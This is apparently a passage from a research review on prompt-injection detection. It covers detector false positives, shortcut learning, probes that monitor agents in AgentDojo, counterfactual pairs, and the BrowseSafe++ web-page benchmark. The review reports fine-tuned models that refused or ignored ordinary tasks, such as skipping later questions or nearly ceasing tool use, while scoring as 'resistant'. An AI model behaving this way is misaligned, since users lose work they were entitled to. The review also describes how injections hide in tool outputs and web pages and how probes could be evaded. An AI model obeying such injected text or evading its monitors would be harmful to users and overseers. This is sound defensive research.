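Shire and Kim tested this with PIDS-Bench, which includes 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects. Of these, 600 are curated prompts that follow fixed guidelines and fall into eight families, such as security education and guardrail design. The other 872 come from three public collections, mostly from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of real conversations with chatbots. Shire and Kim chose these 872 by topic, regardless of whether any detector flagged them. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 prompts from the whole set and agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 cases.

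Their strongest detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, had an F1 of 0.988 on an ordinary test set and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts there. It flagged 48.1% of the curated security-related prompts and 31.4% of the external ones. Shire and Kim then retrained it with 419 additional curated hard negatives, none of which appear in the test. They did the same with DistilBERT, a smaller language model. The table averages five training runs.

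| Measure | DeBERTa-v3, before → after | DistilBERT, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, curated prompts | 48.1% → 0.1% | 48.4% → 1.2% |
| FPR, external prompts | 31.4% → 31.0% | 46.1% → 39.0% |
| FPR, all 1,472 prompts | 38.3% → 18.4% | 47.0% → 23.6% |
| F1, ordinary test set | 0.988 → 0.989 | 0.983 → 0.983 |
| F1, four specialized domains | 0.960 → 0.947 | 0.889 → 0.862 |

With hard negatives, over-defense fell by half in the combined figures, but almost all of the improvement was on the curated prompts. DeBERTa-v3's external false positive rate stayed within normal variation. DistilBERT's fell by seven points, but the change varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

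Adding more hard negatives of the same kind did not help. When Shire and Kim repeated the experiment with 100, 200, 300 and 419 of them, the external FPR showed no trend for either detector.

They also checked whether a different threshold would solve the problem for the detectors trained without hard negatives. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1, looking for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher on the ordinary test and the external FPR at 10% or lower. No threshold did both in any run. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest external FPR averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa-v3 and 27.7% for DistilBERT. Many of the false alarms had high scores. In one run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32.1% of the security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9.

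The change in thresholds does not explain the improvement on curated prompts either. When Shire and Kim ran the original detectors at the retrained detectors' thresholds, the combined false positive rate stayed close to its original level.

These limits apply to the detectors they trained, and other detectors can do better on the same prompts. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged only 8.3% of the external prompts while catching 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test. But its F1 on that test was 0.90, below the required 0.95, and it flagged 41.0% of the curated prompts.

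### How hard negatives can become a shortcut

The hard negatives probably taught the detectors a second shortcut, which would explain the uneven improvement. In the original training data, words such as "disregard" and "directives" indicate an attack. The 419 new prompts use such words harmlessly, but they also share a style because they come from one set of guidelines. A classifier can fit all the data by learning that the words are harmless in that style and suspicious everywhere else. It will then correctly classify new curated prompts as harmless but still flag a real user who uses the same words in a different style. More examples in the same style would only reinforce this exception, which is consistent with the flat results for pool size.

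Shire and Kim hypothesize that classifiers rely on surface cues, but their only direct evidence comes from a simple linear classifier whose word weights they could inspect. Words that refer to overriding instructions had some of its largest weights, and they occurred in 22.7% of the harmless external prompts. The classifier gave a score of 0.850 to a user's request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. Such words are also unreliable signs of an attack. A list of keyword patterns flagged 22.9% of the security-related prompts but caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test.

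Vocabulary explains only part of the false positives on external prompts. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of the prompts with an explicit instruction-like construction, such as giving the model a persona, and 24.7% of the rest. Its FPR was 4.7% on Dolly, 18.3% on OpenAssistant and 37.0% on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the only one of the three sources missing from the training data. That data included paraphrases of other prompts from Dolly and OpenAssistant.

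This suggests that hard negatives should come from many sources, including real users. Shire and Kim did not train on hard negatives that match the external prompts, so it is unknown how much doing so would lower the external false positive rate.

### Position, trigger words and topic in fine-tuned models

Over-defense also affects language models fine-tuned to resist injections without a separate detector. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied two fine-tuning methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. StruQ puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate fields and trains the model to prioritize the instruction. SecAlign trains the model to prefer secure responses over insecure ones. The researchers looked for signs that the models had learned shortcuts based on position, trigger words and topic.

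To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked the model to answer both. The table shows how often they could not extract an answer to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. They call this the refusal rate, although it also includes missing and garbled answers.

| Model | No answer to first question | No answer to second question |
|---|---|---|
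| Llama-3, original | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, original | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama-3 results are hard to interpret because the prompt puts the second question in a separate input field. StruQ trains models not to follow instructions in such a field, so a model that skips the question may be doing what its developers intended, even though the system message asks for both answers. The Mistral prompt has no separate field, so its results are better evidence of a position shortcut.

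The comparison with the original models has another weakness, because the original models' figures come, by the paper's description, from prompts with a single question. It is fairer to compare the two positions within one defended model. A further test gave five questions at once to the original Mistral and to the StruQ version. The original answered each question at about the same rate, while the StruQ version's rate fell sharply from the second question on.

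To test the effect of trigger words, Li and colleagues asked each model whether each of the 113 NotInject prompts with three trigger words was an injection. StruQ and SecAlign had modest and inconsistent effects. The original Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8 of the prompts, compared with 14 for StruQ and 18 for SecAlign. For Mistral, the count rose from 3 to 17 with StruQ and fell to zero with SecAlign.

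The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, with a single trigger word increasing false refusals by up to 50%. The results closest to that figure come from separate detectors, which the researchers included only in this part of the study. Those results also come from comparing NotInject with a different set of ordinary prompts, so they do not isolate the effect of one word. A better-controlled test removes the trigger words from the same NotInject prompts.

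| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | NotInject, three trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the attack-related words from NotInject's prompts eliminated most of ProtectAI v2's excess false alarms but only about a fifth of Lakera Guard's. Something else about the prompts must cause the rest, unless the deletions left text that looked suspicious.

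The evidence for a topic shortcut is the weakest of the three. Average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama-3 with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to topics missing from the defenses' training data, but they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Five of the six averages are within a tenth of a percentage point of those from the two-question test, so the position effect may explain much of the apparent topic effect.

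### Resistance without useful work

A model that ignores the later part of every prompt will also ignore any injection there. It would score as secure on a test that counts only blocked attacks, even if it did little of the work it was given.

An independent researcher found an extreme case in 2026 while fine-tuning the open model Mistral Nemo to resist injections. The benchmark counted an attack as resisted if the model did not make the tool call the attacker wanted. Fine-tuning raised resistance by 82 percentage points. The researcher then ran both versions on 89 prompts without injections. The original model made a tool call on 65 of them, while the fine-tuned model had largely stopped using tools and made a call on only one.

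The same training raised Llama-3.1-8B's resistance from 22.2% to 84.4%, and here the gain was real. On 90 prompts with injections, the fine-tuned model called the tool that the user's task required in 73 cases, declined to act in 3 and followed the injection in 14. It also acted on all 89 clean prompts, as the original model had. The clean test recorded only whether the model acted, not whether it completed the user's task correctly.

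## The same agent run with and without the injection

Hard negatives share an attack's vocabulary but differ from it in other ways, so a detector that flags one may be reacting to its topic, style or source. Counterfactual pairs differ only in the injection, which avoids this problem. Kale and Vishwanath used such pairs to test probes that monitor agents. The probes scored nearly perfectly on the usual test, but in familiar applications they flagged about 80% of the matching moments that contained no injection.

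### Where counterfactual pairs come from

The idea comes from research on language classifiers. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, without unnecessary changes. A classifier trained on the original reviews was right on 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. A classifier trained on both versions was right on 81.7% of the original test reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones. A film's genre is the same in both versions of its review, so a classifier trained on both can't use genre to predict the verdict.

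In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used small edits of this kind only for testing. They measured consistency, which gives a model credit only if it is right on every version of an example. They warned that these tests can show that a model is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can write every possible variation.

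### The standard test for probes in agents

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on eight open models running as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four applications (banking, an office workspace, Slack and travel booking) and places attacks in the data that the agent's tools return. Each example is a point just before the agent acts, which Kale and Vishwanath call a moment. Dong and colleagues label a moment positive if the latest tool output contains an injection, whether or not the agent then obeys it, and negative otherwise. The probe computes a score from the model's activations at the end of the input, before the model starts its reply.

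Dong and colleagues combined four sets of agent instructions, four applications and six types of attack, which gave 92 usable settings. They trained on 8 of these and tested on 16 others whose instructions, application and attack type were all absent from training. The AUC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the eight models. They picked the best layer of each model by its score on the same test, so the results are slightly optimistic. The test is still demanding because it changes the attacks and the harmless text together.

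Taking the negatives only from other moments of attacked runs, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on, is a weakness. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill, and the injection is in the bill, which the agent always opens first. In every attacked run of this task, the moment after the first tool output is positive and all other moments are negative. A rule that always flags the moment after the first tool output gets every label right, regardless of what the output contains. But it also flags the harmless bill when the same task runs without an attack.

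### Seven numbers that nearly match the probes

Kale and Vishwanath measured how well such rules do by fitting a logistic regression on seven numbers, none of them from the model. Four describe the position in the conversation: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

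For six open models, this baseline had an AUC between 0.96 and 0.98 in applications it had trained on and between 0.91 and 0.96 in new ones. Probes trained with Dong and colleagues' method scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the same tests. With the position numbers alone, the baseline scored between 0.80 and 0.86. Including the lengths raised its AUC to the full level, because an injection usually makes a tool output longer.

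*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) had reported a similar problem four months earlier for a web agent that also reads screenshots. For injections in a page's text or a tool's output, a baseline using four numbers reached an AUC of 1.000, while the probe reached only 0.705 and 0.771. This perfect score is partly an artifact of the baseline's design, because one of the four numbers is the difference in length between an input and its clean version, which is zero for every clean example and positive for every attack. Kale and Vishwanath's seven-number baseline is a fairer test because it doesn't use the clean version.

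The probe of Li and colleagues separated screenshots with an attack banner from clean pages with an AUC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's text with meaningless characters, keeping its position, font and color. The probe separated these banners from clean pages equally well (0.998), but separated them from real attacks only about as well as chance (0.489). The AUC for real attacks against harmless instructions in the same banner was 0.718, so the probe may have been somewhat sensitive to meaning. But the test contained only 20 attacked runs, and the harmless instructions came from only five templates.

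Dong and colleagues responded that the earlier study had only 80 runs. In their own data, the gap between training and held-out AUC narrowed as the training set grew, which they took as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts. However, a shortcut that works equally well in both sets produces no gap, and the seven numbers work well even in new applications. Their probe for one model, Qwen3-8B, also had an AUC of 0.965 on data from two other benchmarks. This is better evidence that the probe generalizes, although Kale and Vishwanath did not test their baseline on that data.

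### Five versions of the same moment

To find out what the probes respond to, Kale and Vishwanath used attacks that wrap the attacker's request in a formatted block. They took each moment just after an agent had read one of these attacks and created four variants of that moment. The table shows the versions for an agent that has just opened a bill, with placeholders for the attack.

| Test case | What the bill contains besides its usual text | Should the probe flag it? |
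|---|---|---|
| Real attack | [formatted block] with [attacker's request] | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | [attacker's request] without the block | Yes |
| Clean twin | Nothing | No |
| Harmless look-alike | [formatted block] with a notice that a meeting has moved | No |
| Harmless instruction | A request that readers bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

The clean input in each pair comes from a separate run of the same task, so it could differ from the attacked input in more than the injection. To check this, Kale and Vishwanath replayed clean runs on four of the models with the injection inserted. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the result matched the attacked input token for token.

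The seven numbers do much worse on these comparisons, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.75 against clean twins and 0.59 to 0.65 against look-alikes, which add text of similar length. The standard probe (trained with Dong and colleagues' method) still ranks attacks above clean twins fairly well, with a median AUC of 0.87 over the six models, so it detects something about the injection. But at the default threshold of 0.5, it flagged a median of 80% of clean twins. By Gardner and colleagues' consistency measure, a probe with that rate is right on at most 20% of the pairs, even if it catches every attack.

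### Training on the matched cases

Kale and Vishwanath next added matched cases to the training data. For each formatted attack, they added the matching case without the injection and a look-alike as negatives, and a plain-text version of the attack as a positive. They also added every moment of the clean runs. There were about a tenth as many new negatives as original ones. They reserved half of the harmless notices for testing and did not train any probe on harmless instructions.

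They also replaced the standard probe with a logistic regression that penalizes large coefficients. The table separates the two changes and shows medians over the six models for new tasks in applications that the probes were trained on.

| Measure | Standard probe | New classifier, original data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, attacks against clean twins | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
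| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Plain-text attacks caught | 98% | 97% | 96% |

The new classifier alone lowers the rate from 80% to 59%, so the matched data accounts for only part of the drop to 17%. For look-alikes, almost all of the improvement comes from the data. The data also helped with harmless instructions, which were absent from training, and barely reduced detection of plain-text attacks. These differences don't show up on the standard test, where all three probes score close to 1.00.

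The improvement carries over only partly to other attack formats. All the look-alikes in training used the same formatted block. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two of AgentDojo's other attack formats, the probe trained on matched data flagged 49% of them, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on the original data. Shire and Kim's hard negatives likewise helped most with prompts of the kind used in training.

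### Which addition removes which shortcut

An ablation adds or removes one part of a method at a time to measure its effect. Here, Kale and Vishwanath added each kind of example separately and kept the classifier and layer fixed. The baseline differs slightly from the one in the previous table because the layer is different.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
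|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| With all moments of clean runs | 26% | 91% | 54% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| With plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% |
| With clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |
| With all additions | 17% | 11% | 33% |

Clean twins greatly reduce the position shortcut but barely affect the formatting shortcut. Look-alikes reduce the formatting shortcut the most, and they also somewhat reduce false alarms on clean twins. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helps much less than adding twins, so the benefit comes from harmless examples at the positions where attacks occur.

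Using every moment from the clean runs works nearly as well as using only the twins, so a developer can run the tasks without attacks and add all the moments without matching each attack to its twin. Look-alikes take more work because someone has to write harmless content for each attack format.

### Why pairs must stay on the same side of a split

Both members of a pair should go into the training set or both into the test set. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) gives an example of what can happen when pairs are split. The paper studies a different problem, whether a language model that breaks a text into separate claims replaces some of the text's facts with what it learned in training. Yen trained a probe on pairs of nearly identical inputs. The passage contradicted the original answer to a question in only one member of each pair.

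A random split separated many of these pairs, putting one example in the training set and the other in the held-out set. At one layer, accuracy on the held-out examples was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping both examples of each pair in the same set raised it to 0.56.

The accuracy was below chance because many test examples had a near-copy in the training set with the opposite label. A classifier that gives each test example the label of the most similar training example would get all of these wrong. If they made up 80% of the test set and the classifier guessed correctly on half of the rest, its accuracy would be 10%.

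Leakage can also make a detector look better than it is. In Kale and Vishwanath's data, a clean twin depends only on the user's task, so several attacks can share one. Each model's training set had 445 to 584 formatted attacks but only 111 to 139 distinct twins. If a test attack shared its twin with a training attack, the probe would already have learned to pass that clean moment, and its measured FPR would be too low. Kale and Vishwanath therefore left such attacks out of the test.

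### What the second checks cost

Kale and Vishwanath used the probes' measured error rates to project how many second checks the layered arrangement would need if 1% of tool outputs carried an attack. In familiar applications, at the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, and the probe with matched data would send 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours of checking with the standard probe and 21 hours with the matched-data probe.

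The standard probe's total corresponds to a false positive rate of about 31% on normal tool outputs, much lower than its 80% on clean twins. The twins all come from points in a run where attacks tend to arrive, while ordinary traffic also includes many other points.

An operator who pays for each check would probably raise the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath tried two stricter settings, neither of which needs attack examples from the test. One flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. The other, the local threshold, flags 1% of normal outputs in the application where the probe runs. Each table cell gives the number of checks per million outputs, then the share of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) that the probe flagged.

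| Applications and threshold | Standard probe | New classifier, original data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, default | 315,000 / 100% | 211,000 / 100% | 74,000 / 99% |
| Familiar, from training applications | 20,000 / 79% | 45,000 / 91% | 21,000 / 95% |
| Familiar, local | 18,000 / 86% | 23,000 / 86% | 31,000 / 94% |
| New, default | 290,000 / 100% | 144,000 / 99% | 41,000 / 88% |
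| New, from training applications | 60,000 / 80% | 42,000 / 69% | 37,000 / 82% |
| New, local | 23,000 / 87% | 26,000 / 82% | 21,000 / 74% |

The large reduction in checks seen in familiar applications disappears at the stricter thresholds. With the threshold from the training applications, the standard probe and the matched-data probe need about the same number of checks, but the matched-data probe detects more attacks (95% against 79%). Most of that gain comes from the classifier, which detects 91% with the original data, though it needs about twice as many checks. The comparison is imprecise because each model had only 48 to 163 successful attacks in this setting. The difference between the standard and matched-data probes was statistically clear for three of the six models.

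A local threshold may not keep the FPR at its target either. Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on half of an application's user tasks and measured the FPR on the other half. For Gemma-4-31B in familiar applications, the matched-data probe flagged 16% of normal outputs instead of the intended 1%.

The projected number of checks also depends on how many ordinary tool outputs contain instructions for people. If one in ten did, the totals at the default threshold in familiar applications would rise to 374,000 for the standard probe and 102,000 for the matched-data probe. With the local threshold, they would be 26,000 and 46,000, so the matched data doesn't always reduce the number of checks.

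### Missed attacks in new applications

In new applications, the matched-data probe raised fewer false alarms than the standard probe but missed more attacks. At the default threshold, it flagged 6% of clean twins and 10% of look-alikes, compared with 70% and 94% for the standard probe. It caught 58% of plain-text attacks, while the standard probe caught 95%. The new classifier accounts for only a small part of this loss, since it caught 89% when trained on the original data.

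The ablation suggests that look-alikes caused most of the rest of the drop. Adding look-alikes alone lowered the share of plain-text attacks caught from 87% to 60%, and adding clean twins alone lowered it to 76%. Adding only plain-text attacks raised it to 89%. The share was 56% with clean twins and look-alikes together, and 58% with all the additions.

Part of the problem is the threshold. The matched-data probe gives lower scores in new applications, so a threshold of 0.5 is stricter for it than for the standard probe. It is better than the standard probe at ranking plain-text attacks above their clean counterparts, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.78, and a lower threshold would catch more of the attacks.

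But when the threshold was chosen on local traffic, the standard probe stopped 87% of successful attacks and the matched-data probe stopped 74%, with a similar number of checks. The standard probe did better on every model except Gemma-4-31B, five of the six tested. Kale and Vishwanath explain that a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of normal outputs is above the scores of most clean twins, so the position shortcut causes few false alarms, while most successful attacks still score above the threshold. An operator who can set a strict local threshold therefore has less reason to use the matched data.

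Research on other language tasks suggests another possible cause. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that counterfactual pairs teach a classifier to use the features that the edits change, but can stop it from learning other useful features. For example, if every edit changes a verb, the classifier may learn to ignore numbers, even though changing "two children" to "three children" can also change the correct answer.

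They prove a version of this for a simple linear model with two groups of useful features, only one of which the edits change. Let m be the share of the useful signal in the edited group, measured by squared class means. Under their assumptions, training with the pairs gives a larger error than training without them if

m < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77.

Their experiments show the same effect. A classifier whose training edits all inserted words was right on 67.8% of test examples whose edits replaced words. A classifier trained on the same number of ordinary examples was right on 75.2% of them.

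Training on the look-alikes may have a similar effect. A real attack and its look-alike share their formatting but differ in the request, so training on them pushes the probe to rely on the request. If the probe learns features specific to requests in banking and Slack, it may miss different requests in a travel application. Kale and Vishwanath did not test this explanation, but it would fit the large loss on plain-text attacks, which have no formatting that would mark them as attacks.

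Some of the missed attacks were harmless in practice because the agent didn't obey them. For four of the six models, the agent obeyed a much smaller share of the attacks that the matched-data probe missed than of those it caught. On Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the agent obeyed 8% of the missed attacks and 49% of the caught ones. On gpt-oss-20b, the rates were much closer, at 21% and 29%.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, also compared successful and failed attacks. They adapted Dong and colleagues' probe to two other models and tested how well it distinguished attacks from 1,000 harmless inputs with the same template. The AUC was 0.836 on the first model and 0.683 on the second, well below the results on the standard test. For successful attacks alone, the AUC was 0.873 on the first model and 0.855 on the second.

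The lower overall scores are consistent with a shortcut in the standard test, but they don't establish one, because Gupta and Tembey used single prompts instead of long agent runs, and their harmless inputs were different documents, not copies of the attacked inputs with the injection removed. On the second model, 234 of the 569 successful attacks contained an added passage that made them more effective, and the higher scores on successful attacks may come from the probe responding to that passage.

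### A filter that only counts words

The matched data also helps a filter that has no access to the model's activations. Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, the matched data reduced its false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4%. With the threshold from the training applications, the filter trained on matched data stopped all successful attacks in the median model, compared with 95% for the matched-data probe. At the default threshold, it caught fewer plain-text attacks than the probe, 85% compared with 96%. AgentDojo's attacks reuse a few fixed formats, which probably makes them easy to recognize from their wording.

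The word counter's threshold from the training applications worked poorly on new ones, where the counter stopped only 38% of successful attacks and the probe stopped 82%. With thresholds set on the new applications, the word counter stopped 87% and the probe 74%. The same word counter stopped 99% when trained on the original data, so training on the matched data reduced detection here too.

Kale and Vishwanath did not test released detectors such as Prompt Guard 2, but Liu compared 15 of them by replaying the same tool calls with and without injections and marking an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. The detectors' rankings by false positive rate (FPR) were fairly similar on AgentDojo and τ-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.67. For rankings by detection rate at a 1% FPR, the correlation was only 0.28 and not statistically significant. Similarly, the probes with matched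 data kept their low FPR in new applications more reliably than their detection rate.

### No attacks aimed at the probes

Kale and Vishwanath did not test adaptive attacks. They note that an attacker who knows about a probe can optimize an input to make the model's activations look harmless, so their detection rates apply only to AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

Dong and colleagues tested their probes against two adaptive attacks, and the AUC stayed at 0.956 or higher on both models. One attack repeatedly rewrote the injection and kept the versions that the agent followed, whether or not the probe detected them. The other added a fixed sentence to each injection. Neither attack changed the point at which the injection reached the agent, so a probe that relied partly on position could still have scored well.

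## BrowseSafe++: web pages in matched pairs

Kale and Vishwanath's pairs come from simulated applications and a few fixed attack formats. In October 2026, researchers at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser, and at Purdue and Rutgers universities released a much larger collection of pairs based on real web pages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, describe 38,675 pairs, of which 32,187 contain an injection from a live website. The other 6,488 reuse synthetic injections from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe. (This is not the Chen whose text classifier Jia and colleagues compared with AlignSentinel.)

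The researchers also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on the pairs. It had a higher F1 than any of the 16 larger models they tested, but it had the advantage of training on data from the same source as the test. The paper has no experiment measuring how much the pairing itself helped.

### From a million pages to 32,187 pairs

The pages come from a browser agent in everyday use, which read them between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier was already screening the agent's pages for injections, and Chen and colleagues kept all of the roughly 603,000 pages it flagged. They also added at most 3,000 pages a day that matched any of 25 text patterns. The table shows how many pages remained after each step.

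| Step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,152,315 |
| Duplicates removed | 1,092,957 |
| At least four of six votes for an injection | 58,036 |
| Page rewritten for privacy | 48,092 |
| Injection present in every view of the page | 33,561 |
| Final checks | 32,187 |

The six votes came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which each judged every page twice. Only 5.3% of pages passed. Even if the existing classifier had flagged all of those, only about 11% of the distinct pages it flagged would have contained an injection by this standard. Harmless writing about prompt injection may account for many of the rest. When Google scanned a public archive of web pages for injections, it found a very large number of false positives, many in research papers, educational posts and security articles.

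The remaining pages could contain private information, so a masking model removed personal details. Claude Haiku 4.5 then replaced names and brands and wrote new prose, without changing the layout or the injection. Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed each resulting page, and people inspected about a tenth of them.

The researchers then made two versions of each rewritten page, one with the injection and a control without it. Both have the same user task and expected answer. Each page comes in four views that agents use: HTML, Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree (the outline of page elements that screen readers use) and a screenshot.

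### Attacks that the collection misses

The collection includes only injections on pages that the existing classifier flagged or that matched one of the text patterns. Attacks subtle enough to escape both are missing, so a detector's recall on this benchmark probably overstates its recall on everything the browser agent encountered. The six votes narrowed the selection further and may favor GPT-5.5, which was one of the voters and was later tested on the benchmark.

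Almost 96% of the injections are explicit, using direct commands and familiar trigger phrases, but most of the resume injections that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found contained no explicit instruction. Less explicit attacks, which are rare in this dataset, are probably also harder to detect. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and 1 − FPR) was 84.6% on explicit attacks and 75.3% on attacks that avoid obvious markers.

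The collection also has few hidden injections. In about 8% of the pairs, the injection is somewhere like an HTML comment or a hidden form field, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of web injections in parts of a page that browsers don't display. Requiring the injection to appear in every view, including the screenshot, probably explains some of this difference. Khodayari and colleagues also counted injections in response headers, which an agent may never read.

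### Cues that remain within a pair

The two pages of a pair share their topic, layout and website, but the rewriting may have introduced a new cue for telling them apart. Claude Haiku was told to rewrite nearly all passages of eight or more words, while the injection kept its original wording. An attacked page can therefore contain one passage in a different style from the text around it, unlike its control page.

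Language is another possible cue. Of the injections, 24.4% are in a different language from the page around them, usually English text on a page in another language. A detector that flagged passages that don't match their surroundings could do well on the benchmark but raise false alarms on a real forum, where many people write on one page.

Researchers could check for this problem with look-alikes like Kale and Vishwanath's, by inserting a harmless passage, in its original wording, into each control page and measuring how often the detector flags it. BrowseSafe++ has no such matched look-alikes. Separate results for the synthetic injections from BrowseSafe would also help, but Chen and colleagues report only combined figures.

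### A training loss with a term for the pair

BrowseSafe-Guard consists of two detectors, one for the three text views and one for screenshots. Both start from a small language model with 0.8 billion parameters. During training, the text detector receives the text around the injection on the attacked page and the matching text from the control page.

Let f(x⁺) be the detector's score for the attacked page and f(x⁻) its score for the control. These are raw scores, and a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Training minimizes

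L = ½ [ ln(1 + e^(−f(x⁺))) + ln(1 + e^(f(x⁻))) ] + λ ln(1 + e^(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))).

The first term is large when the attacked page gets a low score, and the second is large when the control page gets a high one. Together they are the ordinary loss for classifying each page separately. The last term is large when the attacked page does not score far enough above its control. The margin m is the desired gap, and λ is the term's weight. For the text detector, m is 0.5 and λ is 0.75.

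Suppose the attacked page scores 2 and the control page scores 1. The detector ranks the two correctly but would flag both at a threshold of 0. The table compares this case with one in which the control page's score has fallen to −1.

| Part of the loss | Scores 2 and 1 | Scores 2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked page | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Control page | 1.313 | 0.313 |
| Average of the two | 0.720 | 0.220 |
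| Pair term, before weighting | 0.474 | 0.079 |
| Pair term × 0.75 | 0.356 | 0.059 |
| Total loss | 1.076 | 0.279 |

In the first case, the pair term still contributes 0.356 even though the gap of 1 exceeds the margin of 0.5. The term falls smoothly as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so training always rewards a wider gap.

The pair term depends only on the gap between the two pages' scores. If the detector learned to add 3 points to any page about shopping, both scores would rise by 3 and the pair term would stay the same. The ordinary terms already discourage this when every attacked page has a control, because the extra points reduce the loss on the attacked page but increase it on the control. The paired data may therefore provide most of the benefit even without the pair term. Chen and colleagues report no training runs without the pair term or with unpaired pages, so their results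 can't separate the two effects.

### BrowseSafe-Guard and the prompted models

The test set has 9,175 pairs. The table gives F1 and FPR in percent for the text detector and some of the larger models.

| Detector | HTML: F1 / FPR | Markdown: F1 / FPR | Accessibility tree: F1 / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 / 1.4 | 93.3 / 7.4 | 93.0 / 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 / 14.3 | 91.3 / 15.1 | 91.6 / 13.8 |
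| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 / 21.0 | 89.0 / 21.2 | 89.7 / 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9 / 22.7 | 90.1 / 19.2 | 90.7 / 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2 / 25.3 | 89.5 / 21.0 | 87.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals counted as flags | 86.6 / 23.6 | 87.2 / 20.4 | 85.9 / 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 / 4.0 | 84.9 / 3.8 | 84.4 / 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 / 1.4 | 26.2 / 6.5 | 23.4 / 4.7 |

GPT-6 Astra misses fewer attacks than BrowseSafe-Guard in two of the three views. Its published scores imply a recall of about 97% on Markdown and 96% on the accessibility tree, compared with about 94% and 92% for BrowseSafe-Guard. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, still has the higher F1 because it raises less than half as many false alarms. Opus 5.5 also raises few false alarms, but it catches only 77% to 80% of the attacks.

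At a stricter threshold, chosen on part of the training data, BrowseSafe-Guard has an FPR of 0.8% to 1.2%, and its recall works out to about 97% on HTML and 83% to 84% on the other two views. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

The comparison gives the small detector an advantage, though. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same pipeline as the test, while the larger models received only a prompt, taken from BrowseSafe, that describes attacks in HTML. Most of the larger models also answered only yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust. In the earlier study, Zhang and colleagues stated that most of the models they tested would match or beat their fine-tuned detector if trained on the same data.

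The prompt may also account for some of the larger models' false alarms. Sonnet 5 helped check the pairs, and a control page had to count as benign in every view to stay in the benchmark. Yet with the detection prompt, Sonnet 5 flagged between 21% and 28% of these control pages.

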